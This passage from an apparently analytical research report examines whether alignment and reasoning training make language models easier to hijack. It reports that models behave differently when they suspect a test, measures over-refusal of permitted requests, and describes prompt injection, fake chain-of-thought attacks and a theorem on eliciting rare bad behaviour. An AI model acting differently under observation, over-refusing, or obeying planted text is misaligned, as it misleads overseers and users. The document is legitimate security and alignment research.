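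The score still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the text's claimed source. This control matters because text that claims to come from the user might work better for reasons unrelated to the score. The score's coefficient was 6.0, so raising the score by 0.1 multiplied the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

This is good evidence that role confusion and successful injection occur together, although it comes from a single model. It is weaker evidence that the model has lost the information in the tags, because the probe detects only one pattern and the model could still contain correct information about the source elsewhere.

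Other work suggests that models can hold relevant information without using it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could detect an injection from the first layer of a model. They then took runs in which the model obeyed the injection and replaced its internal state with the average from runs in which it resisted. In early layers this changed almost nothing, but at the most effective late layer it reversed the outcome in 77% to 92% of cases. For agents that act over many steps, the method did no better than random changes. These results are compatible with role confusion, because detecting an attack is different from knowing who wrote it.

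Ye and colleagues probed only fully trained models, so their study does not show that base models have the same weakness. A base model has not yet learned what the role tags mean. But pretraining probably teaches models to judge a speaker by style, since web text seldom carries reliable labels and style is usually a good guide. Models learn about the tags in later training, which seems not to have given the tags enough weight, even though instruction-hierarchy training aims to do so. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist known injections mainly because they have memorised what attacks look like.

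### Reasoning as a new role to confuse

Reasoning training gives a model a role that earlier assistants lacked, one for its own reasoning, and teaches it to act on the conclusions in that role. The model can then mistake text that resembles its reasoning for something it wrote. This partly restores Liu and colleagues' argument that the training itself creates a weakness. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Attacks that exploited the confusion succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. In 626 attempts to get harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the planted text registered more strongly as the model's own reasoning.

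It is fair to call this weakness a side effect of reasoning training, because a model with no reasoning role could not have it in quite the same form. It is less clear that such training makes models easier to mislead overall. Assistants already had a distinctive style before they had a reasoning role, and that style also overrides the tags. When Ye and colleagues put assistant-style text inside tool tags, the probes still gave it an 85% to 98% probability of being the assistant's.

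The same attack also produced harmful answers 84% of the time from Kimi-K2-Instruct, which the company Moonshot released as a model that answers without extended thinking. Ye and colleagues give no rate for that model without the attack, so the figure may include requests it would have answered anyway. Still, the result suggests that the attack can work on a model that has had little reasoning training. Testing the same model before and after such training would settle whether the training causes the weakness, but they did not do this.

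Later training has reduced the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol resists a fake chain of thought far better than GPT-5.1 did. Ye and colleagues expect this kind of defence to make a model's reasoning less useful. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation has to discount both, so it gains less from reasoning. People who read the reasoning would also learn less about what the model will do. If this is right, training models to identify accurately where text comes from would remove the trade-off.

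### A theorem about rare behaviour

A mathematical argument also suggests that the weakness is general. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it might write next. They then split the model's probability distribution over text into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

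P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has entered a prompt. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

If the ill-behaved part is much more likely than the well-behaved part to produce the prompt, the model will continue in an ill-behaved way.

The theorem needs two assumptions about P₋. Its score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from P₊, which means that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ by more than β on average. Given these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. The number of sentences that suffices is

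(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With ε at 0.1 and some invented values for the rest, this gives:

| Weight of the ill-behaved part (α) | Distinguishability (β) | Sentences that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 | 9 |
| One in a billion | 2 | 13 |
| One in a billion | 10 | 3 |

Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only four sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it, because the length of that prompt depends on the logarithm of α. Under these assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare but leaves it some probability cannot protect a model against every prompt.

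Common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without changing the conclusion. If the developer puts a protective instruction first, the attacker's text has to grow roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to offset the model's own good replies. Choosing the best of n answers adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs.

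### How realistic the assumptions are

The split into two parts is always possible, and language models give every text a nonzero probability. The assumptions about P₋ are much stronger. A model that had learned to answer well even after a long run of bad text would contain no part that stays bad after every prompt, so the theorem would not apply to it. Whether training can produce such a model is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues do show that one assumption can be weakened to let the difference between the two parts shrink slowly as the prompt grows.

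The researchers could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 to behave badly as stand-ins for P₋. Prompts written by a stand-in shifted Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, towards the bad behaviour within a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. This supports the theory for one fairly small model from 2023.

The result covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights and no outside filter. It does not cover models that reason before answering. The logic of the conversation result implies that a well-behaved chain of thought should hinder the attacker, while an ill-behaved one would help.

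The theorem also fits some kinds of manipulated context better than others. Wolf and colleagues' main experiments concern attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a prompt can bring out in a model that already tends toward them. But a model can apply a false definition of spam without having any hidden tendency to misjudge emails.

### The suggestion that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to reach

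Nothing in the proof depends on RLHF, so it also applies to base models, which supports the view that the weakness comes from language models in general. But Wolf and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may lower α while raising β, making bad behaviour rarer but more distinct from the rest. Each sentence of a bad prompt would then shift the model further. Between the first and last rows of the table above, the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer but takes three sentences to reach instead of nine.

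Their evidence is that the estimated β was about five times as large for Llama 2 13B Chat as for its base model, on both behaviours they compared. They call the idea an open conjecture. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2024) repeat it in *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, in a section on vulnerabilities that RLHF increases, but leave out the original "may".

The base model began to give bad responses after a single sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good ones, so the measurements do not show that the chat model was easier to push toward bad responses. The prompts also differed in format, with chat markers between sentences for the chat model and line breaks for the base model. When Wolf and colleagues used line breaks with the chat model, it resisted the prompts. Format may therefore explain part of the fivefold difference in β, and the conjecture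 remains untested in the form relevant to this report.

### Base and trained models compared

Few comparisons of base and trained models involve planted instructions. In one, Wen and colleagues gave the base and released versions of Qwen3-4B identical prompts. The prompts told the model to act as a customer-service agent for an invented company, and then a user's message tried to override that role. The base model complied with 65% of the attacks and the released model with 28%. In both models, a classifier could perfectly distinguish injections from ordinary questions at the first layer, so later training reduced compliance but did not create the ability to represent the attack.

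This comparison is direct evidence against the claim that later training creates the weakness, but it covers only one small model. The released version had gone through every later stage, so the comparison cannot show which stages helped. A base model may also abandon the customer-service role because it never properly adopted it, rather than because it was persuaded to drop it.

Some of the weakness, however, probably does come with the ability to follow instructions, because a model without that ability cannot follow planted instructions either. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) examines JATMO, a defence that fine-tunes a model for one task instead of teaching it to follow instructions in general. Attacks succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-tuned model, and four to ten times less often against the JATMO models. Models that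 did their task better were also easier to attack. But GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from the JATMO models in many other ways, and these results would link the weakness to instruction following in general, not to training for human approval or reasoning.

Training may mainly change whose false evidence a model believes. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested four open models and their base versions on questions that each could answer correctly. They added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer and varied where it appeared. All four base models were most easily misled when the paragraph appeared as an earlier message from the assistant. After instruction tuning, all but Qwen2.5-7B were most easily misled when it came in a separate message from the user. The difference between the two positions usually shrank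 with longer false passages. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models rely more on users. However, a change in which position misleads a model most does not by itself show that the model has become easier to mislead overall.

### Why these comparisons are hard

Base models often fail to answer at all, so the result of a comparison can depend on how researchers count the failures. Suppose they attack each of two models 100 times:

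| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 60 | 100 |
| Answers that follow the attack | 30 | 40 |
| Success rate over all attempts | 30% | 40% |
| Success rate over usable answers | 50% | 40% |

In this invented case, training made attacks more successful by one count and less successful by the other. Both counts are correct, but the first measures what an attacker would achieve, while the second is closer to a measure of how susceptible the model is when it does respond.

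Worked examples or a simpler format may help a base model, but then it no longer sees the same prompt as the model it is compared with. The low rate of hint-following that Dhoot reports for the Olmo 3 base model has this problem. If researchers use the chat format for both models, the base model may never have learned that format. Yao and colleagues ran all their models in both formats, and the choice neither created nor removed the effect of a suggestion placed beside a question. In conversation, though, the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message, and they had to leave it out. The base models in their tests mostly kept their answers when challenged, while small base models in work they cite by Genadi and colleagues gave up about half of theirs. Differences in how the base models were put into a conversation may explain much of that disagreement.

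Trained models are also far more certain of their answers. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the gap between a model's top two answers roughly two to twenty times as large, although accuracy changed by only a few points on three of their four question sets. Counting switched answers can therefore make trained models look less suggestible than their base models when they are not. Their greater certainty also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

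Starting the comparison at the SFT checkpoint avoids most of these problems, because that model can already use the format and usually answers. This comparison can show what preference training or RLVR adds, but not whether the weakness existed before SFT. Even a base model is no longer a clean control for that question, since some developers, including those of Olmo 3, now put instruction data into the last part of pretraining. If such a model follows a planted instruction, it may have learned to do so from examples written for assistants.

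## What alignment costs, and whether robustness has to be paid for

Liu and colleagues call the weakness they found an "alignment tax". The term normally means what a developer gives up by making a system aligned instead of building the cheapest or most capable one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used it in a 2019 talk and credited it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Alignment may make a model worse at some tasks, more expensive to develop, or slower to reach users than a less careful competitor's model. The added development expense can be small. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9 and RLHF another 60, adding less than 2% in total, though this leaves out the work of about 40 contractors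 who wrote and ranked answers. Most research measures only lost performance, probably because benchmark scores before and after training are easy to compare.

### The early measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as the first study of the alignment tax. Askell's team at Anthropic gave models a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. These mild interventions did not reduce the performance of large models.

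In 2022, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that RLHF's effect on performance depended on model size. The small models did much worse on a range of language benchmarks after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples and about as well when it did. They called this an alignment bonus.

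InstructGPT did have losses, although it was large. After RLHF it did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a term to the training objective:

reward − β × (distance from the SFT model) + γ × (log-probability of ordinary pretraining text)

The last term rewards the model for still predicting the kind of text it was first trained on. Adding this term let the model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test, but it still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Raters liked its answers as much as before. Raising β instead worked less well because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

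Lin and colleagues later found similar losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best of the remedies they compared was model merging, which averages the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

merged weights = α × (weights after RLHF) + (1 − α) × (weights before RLHF)

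Setting α to 1 keeps the full effect of RLHF, including its losses, and setting it to 0 removes that effect entirely. Intermediate values kept much of the benefit with smaller losses, and Lin's team improved on this by using different values of α for different layers.

The survey notes that a slight loss remained even so. But it defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance, which makes a strict trade-off part of the term's meaning, though the studies it describes show a side effect that shrank each time researchers changed the training method.

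### What safety training cost reasoning models

The largest losses in this literature come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that had learned to reason from examples, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The responses came from either DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning. They then measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions and used a classifier to judge the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

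| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. DirectRefusal almost eliminated these answers but left the model less accurate than before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The two methods took only 10 and 15 minutes on eight processors.

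Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for the sequence they tested, in which reasoning training comes before safety training. The safety stage contained no mathematics or science. With DirectRefusal, the model went through the same 1,000 examples five times, all of which showed it thinking briefly and then stopping. A model could easily learn from this to think briefly about everything, which would explain why its mathematics suffered so badly. The experiment does not test Ouyang's remedy of mixing in data from the earlier stage, which is an obvious thing to try.

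The results for two other models also make the trade-off between accuracy and safety look less regular. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points without becoming safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little accuracy because the SafeChain examples, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled its own reasoning.

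Several later methods try to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* builds on the idea that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write itself. It also describes RPSA, which during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance. That finding is hard to reconcile with the results for DirectRefusal, unless the fixed wording, not the length, caused the damage there.

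*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. After a warm-up on examples of safety reasoning, it selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for several checkable properties of its answers. It defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. By this measure, DirectRefusal had a tax of 30.9 points and SafeChain 7.1. RECAP had a tax of zero on MATH-500, and AdvChain also reports no loss. These results make it hard to maintain that safety training must reduce reasoning accuracy.

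Learning to reason does not always make a model less safe, either. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers compared 32 open models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. They also warn that post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, may weaken safety. All three models in *Safety Tax* learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so their high rates of harmful answers may come from that method.

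### Three exchanges that people merge

The phrase "alignment tax" tends to run together three different questions:

- **Alignment against capability:** does safety training make a model worse at mathematics, translation or other ordinary work?
- **Safety against over-refusal:** does a model that declines more harmful requests also decline more harmless ones?
- **Capability against resistance to manipulation:** does a model that has become better at its work also become easier to mislead with false or planted text?

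Nearly all of the literature on the alignment tax is about the trade-off between alignment and capability, including the drop in InstructGPT's reading scores and in s1.1's mathematics performance. Huang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect safety score. One of their examples of a harmful question, which many people would want a model to answer, asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. None of these measurements involves a false hint, a false rule or a planted instruction, so the size of the alignment tax doesn't show whether RLHF makes models easier to mislead.

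Anthropic's tests suggest that the three are only loosely connected. The refusal figures below, from the Fable 5.1 system card, cover coding requests that Anthropic's rules prohibit and security work that they permit. The injection figures, from the Opus 5 system card, show the share of attacks on a browser agent that succeeded with thinking on and no added safeguards.

| Model | Refused prohibited requests | Completed permitted requests | Browser injections that succeeded |
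|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused the same share of prohibited requests, but Mythos 5 completed more of the permitted ones, so the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests does not determine its rate of over-refusal. Browser attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. How well a model refuses harmful requests is evidently a poor predictor of how well it withstands planted text.

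Refusals also rose in one newer Anthropic model and fell in another, while resistance to injection improved or held steady in both. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at resisting injections and refusing malicious coding requests, but it also refused more legitimate requests. For the later Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the highest rate of help with permitted security tasks and the lowest rate of refusal for malicious ones among the models compared. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

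### A setting where the trade-off is proved

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple, well-known classification problem in which no method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p = 0.95 and equals its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small.

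A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of many predicts it well. With 10,000 weak features and η at 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will therefore use the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

The attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. That is far too little to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it is enough to move the average of every weak feature from η times the label to −η times the label. The weak features then indicate the wrong label, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on them falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

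Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary data has, under this attack, an accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so 99% ordinary accuracy (δ = 0.01) allows at most 19% under attack. Among 1,000 ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong in about 50, and in those the weak features point the other way. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only 10 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 10 of those 50 disagreements, or 20%. If an attacker reverses the weak features in 1,000 new examples, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in about 950 of them. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the ordinary disagreements, so it again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 190 right. In the other 50, both kinds of feature are wrong, so its accuracy under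 attack is at most 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

The bound loosens quickly as ordinary accuracy falls. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have up to 76% accuracy under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack, and Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a standard type of linear classifier leads to this solution. The trade-off is strict, but in this example a developer can give up about 5 points of ordinary accuracy to gain 95 under attack.

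### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for language models

The proof depends on an attacker who can make examples of one class indistinguishable from examples of another. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on their data. The theorem doesn't apply where such a classifier exists, though a particular model might still fail to be both.

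For many kinds of manipulated context, a reader could clearly be both accurate and robust. If someone changes 7 × 8 = 56 to 7 × 8 = 54 in a solution, the reader can still multiply and get the correct product. If someone plants a request for a pancake recipe, the user's actual request is still there. Prompt injection also adds conspicuous text and usually leaves the rest of the input unchanged, whereas the theorem concerns tiny changes to every feature at once. Language models do often treat planted text as if it came from the user, but when they do, they are failing to use information that is in the input.

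The theorem comes closer to applying when a model can't check a claim. Suppose an assistant answers questions about a company's recent orders. Notes in the files are right 95% of the time, and the assistant's own guesses are right 80% of the time. If forged notes look exactly like honest ones, the assistant has to treat them alike. If it trusts every note, it gets 95% of answers right in ordinary use and none right when an attacker writes the notes. If it ignores every note, it gets 80% right in both cases. It can't get 95% in ordinary use and still get 80% under attack. A reliable record of who wrote each note would remove this conflict, but reasoning about the text alone would not.

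This also applies to Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's worry that making models less sycophantic will make them less responsive to good information. That loss is unavoidable only where good and bad information are indistinguishable.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models can escape the conflict between accuracy and robustness by relying on causes instead of shortcuts, because a cause of the outcome still predicts it after conditions change. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't refute the theorem, since a model that ignored the changeable features in Tsipras's data would still score 95% instead of 99.9%. The paper is in effect arguing that accuracy under changed conditions is a better measure, which is probably true for a model that reads hostile web pages.

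People who discuss security often claim that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general. The security writer Bruce Schneier says so in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the paper behind the general claim is about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might keep trusted and untrusted text separate. Even if Schneier is right, a weakness that nobody can remove completely is a trade-off only if reducing it makes the model less useful.

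### What trained defences cost

The StruQ and SecAlign papers, which describe the two trained defences that Liu and colleagues attacked, report little or no loss of usefulness. Both measure this mainly with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to general requests. The results suggest that the training did no broad damage, but they are less informative about tasks where the user wants the model to act on a document, such as following the installation steps in a file. A model that had learned never to obey text in documents might do badly at those tasks.

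A defence with few drawbacks is also of little use if it fails under attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. One was a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign. It was among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. SecAlign may still have made this model more robust, because the competition compared different companies' models, not the same model with and without SecAlign.

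Other trained defences have had small or mixed side effects. For example, GPT-5-Mini's chat answers became slightly less appealing after IH-Challenge, and vision-language models lost accuracy on unaltered photographs after adversarial training. The image result is closest to Tsipras's setting, where an attacker makes small changes to every pixel.

Safeguards outside the model can have drawbacks too, and in one case a protection against misuse made users more exposed to injection. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving cyberattacks, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In a test of injections against coding agents, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered. None succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those cases may have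 been easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact, and a second set of safeguards that inspects tool results lowered the overall attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05%.

### Injection rates across model generations

More capable models were not easier to attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, although a trade-off between capability and resistance would make them so. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the success rate and the score on GPQA's hardest questions was −0.31 (p = 0.3). The sign is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for false rules, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a modest one in either direction.

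Differences between companies were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude 4.5 family, more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

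Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, turned such attacks into a benchmark. The first version in the table has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the enlarged version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The figures, from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, give the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. All the models used extended thinking.

| Model | First version | Enlarged version |
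|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | not reported |
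| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | 9.2% |

The rate fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, even as the model became more capable, but it barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two columns can't be combined into one trend, because Opus 5's rate more than doubled when the benchmark grew. Some of Opus 5's requests in the second test also went to Opus 4.8.

Tests in which the attacker adapts to the model show a larger improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. With thinking on and no added safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. In the coding test, though, the attacker was trained against earlier models before being used on Opus 5, which may make Opus 5 look more robust than it is.

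Later releases mostly continue the improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as a major step up from Opus 5 in performance and more resistant to injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the small Haiku 5.5 also became more resistant, as well as better at finding security flaws in software. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5's resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that users paste in themselves. A model that gives users more authority than web pages might well show this pattern, because pasted text carries the user's authority, but nobody has tested that explanation.

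Progress has also been uneven. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. VentureBeat points out that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, and that OpenAI's robustness score for tools that connect to outside services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking of models by robustness. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Luna did best, followed by Terra and then Sol. The two tests therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the more capable model is also the safer one.

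### What the trend leaves open

Attack rates fell as capability rose in the same models, which is evidence against any rule that each gain in capability must make models easier to hijack. This doesn't show what effect preference training or reasoning training had. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic may have changed the model's size, data, reward models and defences against injection, and the cards don't report the effect of each change separately. The published rates would look the same whether preference training did no harm or made the model somewhat easier to mislead while training against injections more than made up for it.

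The benchmarks also cover only part of the question, because they all test planted instructions. None measures whether Opus 5 would accept a false definition of spam or a forged date for the Moon landing, and SecAlign's results suggest that a model that resists planted instructions may still accept false rules.

Newer models may also recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's behavioural audits, which simulate conversations and tasks to look for misconduct. The share of transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect what it did, was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These audits are not injection tests, but a model that suspects a test may be more suspicious of a strange instruction in a web page, in which case part of the measured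 improvement would not carry over to ordinary use.
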